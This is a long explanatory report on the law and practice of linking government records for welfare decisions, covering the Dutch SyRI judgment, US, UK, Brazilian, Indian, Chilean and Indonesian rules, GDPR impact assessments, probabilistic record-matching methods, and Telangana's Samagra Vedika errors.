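Her opinion cites a clause under which nothing in the 1988 Act authorises a "national data bank" linking different agencies' records on individuals. The clause prevents agencies from using the Act to justify such a database, but it does not stop Congress from authorising one in another law.

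On 25 September 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended Judge Sooknanan's ruling in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), by six votes to three according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The majority found that section 1373 of a 1996 immigration law likely overrides the privacy statutes. That section forbids any government body or official to restrict the sending of citizenship information to Homeland Security, "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal, state or local law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that section 1373 covers only restrictions imposed by bodies and officials, not those imposed by a confidentiality law itself. The majority called this distinction illusory, because an official who refuses to share data has to invoke some law. The decision is provisional, and the appeal continues.

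The majority's reasoning covers citizenship and immigration status, so it does not support demands for income or benefit records. But many welfare offices also record immigration status. Section 1373 also names local governments, so a city that promises applicants confidentiality may be unable to keep that promise for immigration status. The safest course is not to record it unless a programme's rules require it.

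The same decision is useful to people for whom a match gives the wrong result. A member of the groups that sued, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana, had a Social Security record that did not show her new status. The Court accepted that having to produce extra proof would be enough of an injury to let her sue.

### Listed purposes in the United Kingdom

Section 35 of Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share personal data only if the Act's schedules name them and regulations approved by Parliament specify the objective. The objective must be to improve or target a public service or to help people receive a benefit, and it must also aim to improve people's well-being. Regulations made in 2018 specified four objectives: helping people with multiple disadvantages, helping people retune their televisions, reducing fuel poverty, and reducing water poverty. English councils are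 among the bodies that can use this power. They may ask for data, but the body that holds it may refuse, and data protection law still applies to any data it shares.

Sections 36 to 39 cover energy and water companies. A government department may tell a supplier which customers qualify for help, so that the supplier can reduce their bills without waiting for an application. The supplier may also share data with the department. The Warm Home Discount, a yearly rebate on energy bills, largely works this way. It closely matches use A in the invented city, except that the British supplier learns who is poor, while the invented city would write the letter itself.

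Anyone who unlawfully discloses data received under these powers can go to prison for up to two years. But section 40 lets public bodies reuse data received under section 35 for other purposes in some circumstances, including to prevent or detect crime. Because benefit fraud is a crime, data shared to help a family could be used to investigate that family for it. Parliament put routine data sharing to combat fraud in a separate chapter and required a minister to review it after three years, but the section 40 exception partly undermines this precaution.

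### Conditions on sharing in Brazil

In Brazil, Presidential Decree 10.046 of 2019 let federal bodies share data widely and created a central register of citizens. The national bar association and the Brazilian Socialist Party challenged it. On 15 September 2022, the Supreme Federal Court let most of the decree stand but attached conditions.

A federal body now needs a legitimate, specific and explicit purpose for sharing personal data. The sharing must be compatible with that purpose, involve only the data the purpose requires, and follow Brazil's general data protection law. That law requires public bodies to publish what they do with personal data and why. Only bodies that can prove a real need may use the central register. The judges also objected that the committee supervising the sharing was made up of government officials, and they required a more independent and varied membership.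 The same objection would apply to the American Data Integrity Boards, which consist of an agency's own officials.

These conditions resemble European purpose limitation, although the court applied them to a decree that was not backed by a detailed statute. The Court of Justice was stricter in the Romanian case, where it did not accept an agreement between two agencies as a substitute for legislation.

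### State benefits under India's 2023 Act

Section 7(b) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows the state, including local authorities, to process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate or licence if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has already consented to the state's use of their data for some benefit, even if it was a different one. The second is that the data is already in a government database that the central government has officially notified for this use. The second condition lets an office look for eligible people in existing files without asking them.

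The rules published in November 2025 require the office to use only necessary data, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, secure it, and give people the contact details of someone who can answer questions. Accuracy is a serious concern in India, where matching errors have caused people in Telangana to lose benefits. But the Act grants the rights to see and correct data only where the processing is based on consent. If an official finds a family in a notified database, the family may therefore have to rely on that official to make sure its data is correct.

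Under the timetable published with the rules, section 7(b) and the standards take effect in May 2027, so the Act offers no protection against careless linking of records until then.

### Chile's household registry after December 2026

Chilean agencies use the Registro Social de Hogares, the national household registry, to decide who qualifies for many benefits. Families apply through their municipality, and the social development ministry ranks them using income, property and other records from across government. Chile's previous data protection law, from 1999, had no specialised authority to enforce it. Law 21.719, published in December 2024 and effective from 1 December 2026, creates one.

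The new law leaves the registry's links in place. It lets public bodies share data, including whole databases, when both are acting within their legal powers and the recipient needs the data for its functions. They may also share data to grant people benefits or to spare them repeated paperwork. The recipient must have a specific use for the data and may not use it for anything else. The ministry can therefore still fetch tax records to rank households, but another agency that obtains the ranking for a housing subsidy cannot use it to look for tax evaders.

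Households also gain rights over automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the right to an explanation and to human review. If a public body breaks the law, the new agency can fine its head between 20 and 50 percent of a month's pay. This penalty is unusual and perhaps shrewd, because a fine on a ministry's budget costs the responsible official nothing. The law is so new that it is unclear whether the agency will impose such fines.

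### Indonesia's integrated registry

Indonesia has gone furthest in linking data expressly so that AI can recommend who should get help. A 2025 presidential instruction ordered ministries to replace several overlapping poverty databases with one national socio-economic registry, which the statistics bureau maintains. The government is now linking the registry to data from other sources, including the state electricity company and the national health insurer.

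GovInsider's *Indonesia moves towards data interoperability to power AI-driven social protection* quotes Rahmat Danu Andika, a member of the government's digital transformation committee, on how Indonesia uses AI and linked data in social protection. AI already checks at registration that the applicant is a real person who is present, rather than, say, a photograph. The linked data then support recommendations about eligibility. The pilot began in the regency of Banyuwangi and spread to more than 40 regencies and cities ahead of a national launch. Previously, officials often relied on data that were three or four years old. People can now file a correction through a system connected to the statistics bureau.

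Andika acknowledges that someone who has just lost a job may still look ineligible because no database has recorded the change yet, so he wants excluded people to be told why and be able to correct the data. He maintains that combining sources gives more accurate recommendations than using a single one, but the article does not give error rates, compare the results with the old method, or explain how much weight officials give to a recommendation. Until the government publishes figures on accuracy, the pilot shows that agencies can connect the data but reveals little about whether AI makes good recommendations.

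Indonesia's legal basis for linking records is also weaker than Britain's. A presidential instruction directs officials, much like an American executive order, and sets few limits that a citizen could enforce. The country's 2022 data protection law sets the general rules, including a legal basis for public service tasks. Ferro and colleagues consider a national law of this kind the ideal foundation for welfare data, and suggest protocols with robust assurances as the fallback.

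The table compares the rules in the six countries. For the United States it covers only matches that use federal records.

| Country | Who authorises linkage | What notice is due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress, through other statutes; the agencies then sign a matching agreement | Public notice of the database and the match; notice to the person and a chance to contest before a payment stops | The agency's own Data Integrity Board, and the courts |
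| United Kingdom | Parliament, by naming the bodies and approving the objectives | Information under data protection law, subject to exemptions | The data protection regulator; criminal courts for unlawful disclosure |
| Brazil | Federal bodies, under the 2019 decree and the Supreme Court's conditions | Published purpose, legal ground and practices | The data protection authority and the courts |
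| India (from May 2027) | The Act, for people who consented to an earlier benefit; otherwise the central government, by notifying databases | Contact details and a way to exercise any rights | The Data Protection Board |
| Chile | Laws that define both bodies' functions | Public information about the processing | The new data protection agency and the courts |
| Indonesia | The president, by instruction, within the 2022 law | Information on the purpose and legal ground | An authority that the 2022 law requires the president to establish |

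## Testing whether the linkage is necessary and proportionate

Even when a law permits agencies to link records, a particular link may not be justified. In the EU, a city usually has to assess whether it is in a written data protection impact assessment under the GDPR before joining any data. It may later have to defend the link in court, often under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case under Article 8 even though it had a statute, a legitimate aim and an impact assessment of sorts.

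### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The cases it lists include extensive profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects, and large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. For other projects, guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 list nine warning signs, and a project that shows two of them usually needs an assessment. The signs include matching datasets, processing data on a large scale and using data about vulnerable people, so a project that links welfare records will nearly always need an assessment.

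Under Article 35(7), the controller must at least:

- describe the processing and its purposes
- assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes
- assess the risks to the people concerned
- set out the measures that will reduce those risks

A proper description of a linked dataset lists every source, every field the city takes from each, and everyone who receives the result. The necessity assessment is the easiest part to fill with assertions. A useful one compares the link with less intrusive options, such as using fewer sources, getting a yes-or-no answer instead of an income figure, or not linking at all, and explains what the city would lose by choosing them.

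The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when someone proposes adding a new source.

If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen if the project is complex, and can use its other powers, including a ban. National law may also require the authority's permission for processing related to social protection. The consultation requirement is weak because the controller rates the remaining risk itself, so a city that rates it as medium does not have to consult the authority under Article 36.

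Poor assessments tend to have the same faults. They are dated after the contract with the software supplier, the risks they list are fines and bad press for the city, and they show no sign that anyone considered an alternative and rejected it.

### The human rights test

The Hague District Court (2020) set out the Article 8 test in its SyRI judgment. A public authority may interfere with private life only in accordance with the law, for one of the aims the article lists, and where necessary in a democratic society. People must be able to foresee how the law will affect them, as with a legal basis under the GDPR. The aims include the country's economic well-being, which covers fighting benefit fraud.

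Linking databases is necessary only if it meets a pressing social need, its benefit to society is in fair balance with the intrusion, and no less intrusive method is reasonably available. Governments have some discretion in judging this. But the Dutch court also drew on a British case about police storage of DNA and fingerprints, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a state pioneering a new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The Dutch court applied this principle even though the Netherlands had not claimed to be a pioneer.

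A controller conducts its own impact assessment, but under Article 8 a judge examines the project and can also examine the statute it is based on. A city that follows its national law exactly may therefore still lose in court if that law fails the test.

### How SyRI selected people

Dutch agencies agreed in 2003 to work together against fraud, and an early project used data on household water use. The law that gave SyRI a statutory basis took effect in 2014. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had objected that the proposals hardly limited what data the system could collect. Parliament passed them without debate, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021).

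A project began when two or more agencies sent a request to the social affairs minister. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and the national benefit agencies could take part. The agencies had to state the project's aim, start date and length, the data each would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. Each agency also had to show that the project needed its data, that no less intrusive method would do, and that any harm to people was proportionate to the aim. A steering group drawn from agencies that fight fraud advised the minister, who announced the project's start in the Government Gazette.

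The rules allowed 17 categories of data. Six concerned money: taxes, property, pensions, debts, education funding, and benefits and allowances. The others were work, housing, identity details, business activities, permits, health insurance status, duties to return to work, duties to take civic integration courses, past fines and sanctions, compliance history, and grounds for excluding a person from a benefit.

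The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It joined the files, replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes, and kept the key in a separate file. A program then compared the coded records with the risk model. A person received points for each indicator that applied to them and became a potential hit if their total reached a preset cut-off. The state told the court that the points depended partly on how improbable an indicator was, with rarer ones scoring higher.

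Suppose the invented city used such a model, which assigned 5 points for a second address on file, 3 for owning a car and 2 for very low water use, with a cut-off of 6. A recipient with a car and low water use would score 5 and stay off the list. One with a second address and low water use would score 7 and become a hit, even if the second address was her sister's, where she had been sleeping since she left her husband.

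A trait's rarity alone is a poor guide to whether someone is cheating. Few recipients are twins, but that does not make twins more likely to cheat. An indicator is useful only if it is more common among people who break the rules than among those who follow them. The state said it had verified its indicators in practice, but it gave the court no evidence of this.

After the comparison, the Inlichtingenbureau restored the identities behind the hits and sent those records to the ministry without the key. It had to destroy its own files within four weeks. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided which hits deserved investigation, and the minister sent risk reports on those people to the participating agencies. Police and prosecutors could also request the reports. If the analysts dropped a hit, the ministry had to destroy that person's data within four weeks of finishing the analysis.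 Most other data had to be destroyed within two years of the project's start, but a risk report could stay in a register for up to two years after it was entered.

The design showed some care, because the codes kept everyone at the ministry from seeing the names of people the model had not selected. But the model still processed everyone whose records the agencies had supplied, and almost none of these people knew.

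### What the court accepted

The judges accepted more of the government's argument than the outcome suggests. They agreed that social security depends on public support, that fraud erodes this support, and that the state should use new technology to combat fraud. They also found the need to do so pressing. The claimants, a coalition of civil society groups and the trade union federation FNV, had not disputed the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud.

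The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results. The court answered that, under European case law, a state can show a pressing need without first proving that a system works. This was generous, because 22 projects had used SyRI or a precursor between 2008 and 2014, so evidence of whether it worked should have existed by then. A city would be unwise to rely on the same leniency in an impact assessment, since it is hard to call a link necessary without knowing whether it produces results.

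The court also considered the law's stated purpose specific enough. The law allowed agencies to cooperate against misuse of public funds in social security, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The court did not object to risk profiles as such. Earlier Dutch rulings had accepted them for choosing whom to inspect, but in those cases the agencies had exchanged limited data and had objective grounds for the profile.

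### Why the legislation failed

The law did not specify the indicators or how the model and the analysts worked. In court, the state described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to show it, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the description. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the law allowed both.

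Secrecy made it hard for people named in a risk report to defend themselves and prevented outsiders from checking for discrimination. SyRI had run only in what officials called problem districts. The claimants argued that a search concentrated on such places finds more irregularities there, which then seems to confirm their reputation. The court did not think that choosing these districts was always disproportionate, but it saw a risk that the system would make links based on low social status or a migrant background. It could not tell whether the analysts' check removed such links.

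The government's worry about evasion deserves some weight, since a recipient who knows that a second address adds 5 points may conceal it. But the court objected to hiding the indicators without other legal safeguards to compensate. It did not demand full publication in every case, which may allow for alternatives such as an independent body that examines the indicators in confidence.

The second problem was the breadth of the data. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the 17 categories left out. The law limited each project to the data it needed, but each agency judged that need only for its own files. A tax office can reasonably conclude that its income data would help, and a housing office can conclude the same about its addresses, without either considering what the two reveal when combined with debts, pensions and past fines. Nobody independent assessed the whole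 linkage before it began. The steering group could not fill this gap, because its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The state had carried out an impact assessment for the legislation before the GDPR applied, and argued that it therefore needed none for individual projects. Article 35(10) of the GDPR allows this exemption where a law regulates the processing and the legislature has already assessed it. The court could not establish whether the old assessment met the GDPR's standard, and the state had not explained why such an intrusive system needed no assessment for each project. The court counted only five projects since the law took effect, few enough to assess individually.

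### What the judgment left undecided

The court found that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It used three GDPR principles (transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation) to interpret Article 8. Having found that violation, it declined to examine the specific GDPR articles on which the claimants relied. Many summaries wrongly report that it found breaches of the GDPR. The court's own press summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, names only the Convention.

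The judges therefore did not decide whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, although they held that such a report significantly affects a person's private life. They also left open whether the law was clear and foreseeable enough to pass the first part of the Article 8 test.

The remedy was narrow too. The court removed the binding effect of section 65 of the act on work and income agencies (the SUWI Act) and of the chapter of a decree that set out SyRI's procedure. Section 64, the general power under which agencies share data to fight fraud, remains in force. The court refused to order the state to publish the models from two projects or to destroy all the data it had collected. The case did not cover fraud models that municipalities ran themselves, such as Rotterdam's.

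Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the ruling's immediate effects were limited, because it depends heavily on SyRI's particular features. The ruling leaves the legislature free to try again with less data, visible indicators and an outside review.

### Dutch law since the judgment

Section 65 remained on the statute book for years after the court's judgment of 5 February 2020 made it unusable. A bill on proactive services would delete it, backdated to the day of the judgment, according to a 2026 note by Aartsen, the minister for work and participation.

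The Netherlands has since passed a broader law on linking. The Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS in Dutch) took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships: the Financial Expertise Centre, a centre that traces criminal and unexplained wealth, regional centres against organised crime, and the Care and Safety Houses, which deal with people who have complex problems. None of these exists mainly to check benefit claims. The act also leaves agencies free to share data under other laws, so it does not replace section 64.

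The text of the act, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), responds to several of the faults in SyRI.

| Fault in SyRI | Rule in the partnerships act | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret indicators and model | The partnership must explain its patterns and indicators, or other underlying logic, to the public | The explanation may be too general to help anyone contest a result |
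| No way to check how the system reached a result | A ban on algorithms whose results nobody can trace and verify; a person must review each result before the partnership releases it | The reviewer has to judge whether the result came about carefully, which is less than judging whether it is right |
| No independent review of the whole linkage | A committee assesses the legality of new and changed processing | The partners set up the committee themselves, and it only advises |
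| Only general supervision after the fact | Regular privacy audits, with copies to the data protection authority | An audit comes after the processing has begun |

The act's retention rules are looser than SyRI's. Partnerships must delete or anonymise personal data when they no longer need it, and normally within five years, compared with two years under SyRI.

In *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands defends the act on the grounds that clear agreements prevent information from becoming fragmented and officials from being unsure what to do. This is a fair point, since agencies already worked together and a statute at least makes the terms of their cooperation visible.

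Opponents feared that the bill would bring back the old system on a larger scale. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 called the bill "super-SyRI" and said it gave authorities carte blanche to connect data and cast suspicion on innocent people. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that FNV and the National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients, feared repeats of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data protection authority opposed several drafts of the bill.

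Parliament changed the bill substantially before passing it, and the Council of State concluded that the changes largely met its requirements, according to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1*. A further act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), gives parliament a role when the government designates more partnerships, which partly addresses the complaint about a carte blanche.

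The "super-SyRI" label describes the act's reach more accurately than its rules. Partnerships can process criminal records and include private companies, which SyRI's agencies could not do to the same extent. But the act's rules on explanation and traceable algorithms are much stronger than anything in the SyRI law. The act still does not require an outside body to judge the whole linkage before it starts.

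The proactive services bill is closer to use A in the invented city. It would let municipalities and the national benefit agencies approach people who may be missing out on support. The lower house passed it on 29 September 2026, and it then went to the Senate. *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* (Enneking, 2026) reports that municipalities could exchange information with the tax authority for this purpose. Agencies could choose whether to do this outreach. According to an explanatory note published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), those that did would have to process the available data it required, so that confidentiality clauses in welfare law could not block the outreach.

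The bill's draft article 73b barred agencies from reusing data for enforcement if it had been supplied specially for outreach. Edgar Mulder, a member for the right-wing PVV, proposed removing this ban, arguing in *Gewijzigd amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder* (2026) that the law must not oblige the state to ignore concrete signs of abuse. 1848.nl's *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (2026) summarises a letter in which the minister advised against the amendment because outreach and enforcement are different purposes.

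Mulder's argument has some appeal, since few taxpayers would want an official to overlook an obviously false claim. But the bar does not stop an agency from finding the same fraud through its ordinary checks, and its protection of people who answer a letter does not depend on the goodwill of the office that sent it.

### Assessing the invented city's two projects

For use A, the invented city should start with the least intrusive option. It could post a leaflet about the energy subsidy to every household, which requires no linking but leaves people to work out whether they qualify. It may be better for the tax authority to select low-income households and post the letters itself. The city would then learn nothing about a household's income until the household applied. The tax authority would need a list of current subsidy recipients to exclude them, but sharing that list discloses far less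 than sending the city up to 140,000 income records.

If the tax authority cannot or will not do this, a yes-or-no answer on income is probably proportionate, provided the city deletes the answers once it has sent the letters. The assessment should treat the tax, registry and utility data as one linkage. Otherwise each office will approve its own contribution, as the Dutch agencies did.

In use B, the income comparison is again easier to defend than the risk score because it resembles the limited, objective profiles that earlier Dutch rulings accepted. A municipality that also uses water and energy data in its ranking has to justify the additional intrusion by what those data reveal.

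Suppose the invented city assesses the linkage and then runs a small trial on 5,000 recipients. The income comparison flags 400 people, and inspectors find that 120 of them (30%) have incorrect claims. Adding utility data flags another 300, of whom 6 (2%) have incorrect claims. To find those six, the city has to examine the utility consumption of all 5,000 recipients and send inspectors to 294 households whose claims are correct. That would be disproportionate even if the city published the indicators.

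The invented city should therefore drop the utility data from use B and record these figures in its assessment, so that the next manager who proposes adding the data has to explain what has changed. Even the income check can lead the city to stop a payment. If the city cannot reduce that risk, for example by having staff verify each discrepancy before they stop a payment, it has to consult the data protection authority and allow up to fourteen weeks for the advice.

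## Matching records about the same person or household

Record linkage means deciding whether two records describe the same person. An impact assessment can list every source a city wants to join without explaining how the city will make that decision. Linkage can produce false matches, which join the records of different people, and missed matches, which leave one person's records separate. Steps that reduce one kind of error usually increase the other.

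### Identity numbers and fixed rules

The simplest method is exact matching on a shared identity number. If the registry and the tax file both record the number correctly, the software can link the two records even if the person's surname or address has changed.

Older files often lack the number, though. Someone then has to add it by matching names and birth dates, which is the problem the number was meant to solve. Germany is adding its tax number to about 50 registers. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (Schnell and Weiand, 2026) reports that a pilot with the national weapons register could assign a number to only about 90 percent of the people in it. A shared number also removes an obstacle to linking that reassured Germany's constitutional court in 1983.

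Without an identification number, an office can match records by a fixed rule, such as requiring surname, first name and date of birth to agree. Anyone can understand the rule and check how it was applied to them. But it fails to link a person's records whenever two offices spell the name differently, which is why Amnesty International (2024) considers rule-based matching unsuitable for the databases of the Indian state of Telangana. Programmers can loosen the rule, say by allowing one wrong letter, but it still gives a match on a very common surname as much weight as a match on a rare one.

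### Weighing the evidence for a match

In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method that weights each field separately, using two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that two records agree on the field when they belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors. The second, u, is the probability that the records agree on the field by coincidence when they belong to different people.

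If a field agrees, it gets a weight of log2(m/u), where m is the probability of agreement for a true pair and u is the probability for a false one. If m is 0.95 and u is 0.01 for surnames, agreement is 95 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one, and the weight is log2(95), or about 6.6. If the surnames differ, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), or about −4.3. The software adds up the weights of all the fields, and each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is a true match.

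Two records can also partly agree on a field. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (Hu and Reiter, 2025) describes a version that sorts pairs of names into four levels of similarity, each with its own weight, so "Schmidt" and "Schmitt" can count more toward a match than two unrelated names.

The invented city might use these weights to match its registry with the income records:

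| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 0.00004 | +14.5 | −4.3 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |

A pair that agrees on everything scores 28.6. The score needed to accept a match depends on how rare true matches are. The invented city's 30,000 registry entries and 140,000 income records make 4.2 billion possible pairs. If 28,000 registered people have an income record, only one pair in 150,000 is a true match. A pair therefore needs a score of about 17 to be more likely right than wrong.

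The method can score records of two different people higher than two records of the same person. Records of twin sisters with the same surname, birth date and sex but different first names score 18.8. Two records of one woman who took her husband's surname and told only the tax office score 17.7. A threshold of 17 accepts both pairs, 18 accepts only the twins' records, which is the wrong match, and 20 rejects both.

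The method makes this mistake because it assumes that fields agree independently of each other, but twins usually share both a birth date and a surname. Adding the name at birth would help in the married woman's case but would not separate the twins.

### Thresholds, review and blocking

Suppose the invented city chooses a threshold that finds 95 percent of the 28,000 true matches, or 26,600, and lets through one false match per million pairs. With 4.2 billion pairs, that rate produces 4,200 false matches. The city then has 30,800 links, and roughly one in seven connects a person to somebody else's income.

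The invented city could notice this without checking any cases, because it would have more links than registry entries. Allowing only one link per record would remove some of the errors, but a registered person with no income record may still be linked to a stranger's. The figure of 28,000 true matches is also optimistic, since real registries contain many children and people who work for cash. With 15,000 true matches and the same error rates, only 77 percent of the links would be correct.

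For 99.9 percent of its links to be right, the invented city could make only about 27 false matches, or one per 150 million pairs. A threshold that strict would probably also miss some of the 26,600 true matches. That loss is worth accepting for use B, the fraud checks, because a false match can make an honest recipient a suspect, whereas a missed match lets an undeclared wage go unnoticed for a while. For use A, the subsidy letters, either error leads only to a missing or pointless letter.

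Many offices set two thresholds. The software accepts pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and staff decide the rest in a step called clerical review. A reviewer who sees only the same four fields can do little better than the software, so the reviewer needs new information, such as a previous address, a document or a phone call. Schnell and Weiand estimate that anything beyond a glance takes at least 15 minutes a case. At that rate, 3,000 doubtful pairs in the invented city would take one person 750 hours.

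Comparing billions of pairs also takes a lot of computing. Software reduces this by blocking, which means comparing only records that share some value, such as a birth year. If birth years in the invented city were spread evenly over 70 years, blocking on them would leave 60 million pairs. But if one of a person's two records has the wrong birth year, the software never compares them, and adjusting the threshold cannot recover the match. The usual remedy is to run several passes, each blocking on a different field. Blocking reduces false matches much less than it reduces computing, because it keeps the pairs that are most alike.

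Agencies can also match encrypted identifiers, which hides the names from staff but leaves any errors in them.

### What counts as a household

Most anti-poverty benefits depend on the household, which few databases describe directly. A tax record is about one person, and an electricity contract is about an address and whoever pays the bill. A social registry usually lists the people an applicant named, perhaps several years ago.

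Germany's resident registers do not record households, so its statistical office has to construct them. Schnell and Weiand consider this error-prone without a survey. A shared address is weak evidence of a shared household, because two families may rent one flat, and students often stay registered at their parents' home after moving out.

Errors about individuals also accumulate across a household. If the invented city has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each adult's income record, it will find all three records for a household of three adults only 86 percent of the time. An official who sees only the household's total cannot tell that a record is missing. The city should therefore store the number of incomes it found alongside the total, and the date when someone last confirmed who lives there.

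### A simulation of Germany's 2031 census

Germany plans to base its 2031 census almost entirely on government registers. To find people who have moved away without telling anyone, the statistical office will look in ten other registers for "signs of life", meaning contact with an authority within the previous year. A missed match can therefore make a resident look absent. The office wants to link the registers by tax number, but some registers may not include it by then, so the office would have to match their records by name and birth date.

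To test how well that would work, Schnell and Weiand created a synthetic population of 80.2 million people in realistic households, with names that fitted their age and family. They derived a resident register and a second register from this population, added typing errors and outdated details, and linked the two with Splink, the program the statistical office uses. Because they knew who everyone was, they could count every mistake. They ran 1,458 scenarios, which differed in the identifiers available, the share of records with an identity number, the overlap between the registers, the duplicates, the age of the data and the error rate.

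The table gives the average share of true matches found when no record had an identity number and there were no duplicates.

| Assumed errors | Name, birth date and sex | The same plus place of birth | All identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.19% | 99.13% | 99.31% |
| Medium | 94.31% | 98.45% | 98.90% |
| High | 90.82% | 96.79% | 97.27% |

In all nine cases, at least 99.93 percent of the links were correct. Schnell and Weiand had set the software to avoid false matches, as is customary in German official statistics, so most of the errors were missed matches.

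Place of birth made a large difference to the results, but adding the birth name, country of birth and location improved them only slightly. This matters for data minimisation, because an office that asks for every identifier it can get should have to show what each one contributes.

Small percentages still mean many people in a country of this size. For large registers without identity numbers, Schnell and Weiand expect between 500,000 and 1 million missed matches per register, even under optimistic assumptions. When the data were current, had no duplicates and included identity numbers for 90 percent of records, the total ranged from about 53,000 to 732,000, depending on the error rate and the identifiers. In the worst scenarios it reached 4.9 million. For one register, reviewing 450,000 cases by hand would take about 66 people one year and cost around €3.6 million.

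These totals are uncertain because nobody has published error rates for the registers. Schnell and Weiand took their rates from a two-year study of young people at schools in Hamburg and multiplied them by 4, 8 or 16 to allow for errors that build up over time. Nobody knows which multiplier is realistic. Other assumptions make the linkage look more accurate than it would be in practice. For example, the simulated identity numbers are always correct, and the names have already been cleaned. The comparison between sets of identifiers is probably more reliable than the totals, and it is also more useful to a city.

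### Which groups fare worst

There are good reasons to expect linkage to fail more often for some groups, but few studies measure the difference. Schnell and Weiand do not break down their results by group, although they built some group differences into their simulation. They used separate error rates for people born in Germany and people born abroad because the Hamburg study had found that these rates differed. They also assumed more errors for people in care homes and other shared institutions. These choices reflect informed expectations and are not evidence of how much linkage failure differs between groups.

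The most common discrepancy in the Hamburg names was that one register held all the parts of a name and the other only some, such as "Thomas Peter" and "Thomas". This problem is probably more common for people whose naming customs don't fit a form's boxes well. In Telangana, the many languages and dialects add to the variation in spelling.

Gaps in the registers cause further problems for people who appear in few of them. Of the ten registers in the German plan, only the family benefits register covers children, so if the software misses a child there, no other register can supply the sign of life. An official evaluation of Germany's register of foreign nationals found that its addresses were not up to date.

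A city can measure the differences itself. To estimate false matches, staff check a random sample of accepted links from each group against documents. To estimate missed matches, they take people whose records they have already joined by identity number, hide the number and count how many the software still matches. Both checks need to cover each group separately, because an overall success rate of 99 percent can conceal a much lower rate for a small group.

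### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

In Telangana, a family needs a food security card, or ration card, to buy subsidised rice. Families that own a four-wheeled vehicle or have a member with a regular job do not qualify. In 2016, the state began checking this with Samagra Vedika, a system that the company Posidex had first built for the Hyderabad police. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes how the system combines up to 30 databases into profiles of more than 30 million residents. If the software finds a close enough match between the family's records and those of, say, a car owner, it marks the family as ineligible. Officials may overrule it, but they have to give reasons and evidence.

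According to Amnesty International, a state presentation to the World Bank suggests that the system compares names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names. The exact method and threshold are secret. The state refused to release the code because Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year preparing to test the company's general matching product with made-up records, but could not run the test because access cost too much.

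Amnesty International suspects that the state has an incentive to accept doubtful matches, since it must find enough fraud to justify the system's cost. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it without knowing the threshold for accepting a match.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. In 2021 the authorities rejected her renewal application because the software had mistaken her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the error, then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which the investigation found to be untrue. Another applicant, Maher Bee, was refused over a car although her husband cannot drive because his leg is paralysed. In November 2023, the state's High Court declared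 her eligible for a card, but only when the government next issued them.

The state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. Samagra Vedika was not in use before 2016, so it cannot have caused all of these cancellations. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered field checks of all the cards cancelled under central government directives issued in 2016. It also told the state's most senior official to explain what checks, if any, had preceded the cancellations. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) quotes the judges' words at the hearing in its title. The order was interim, and the case was still before the court in January 2024.

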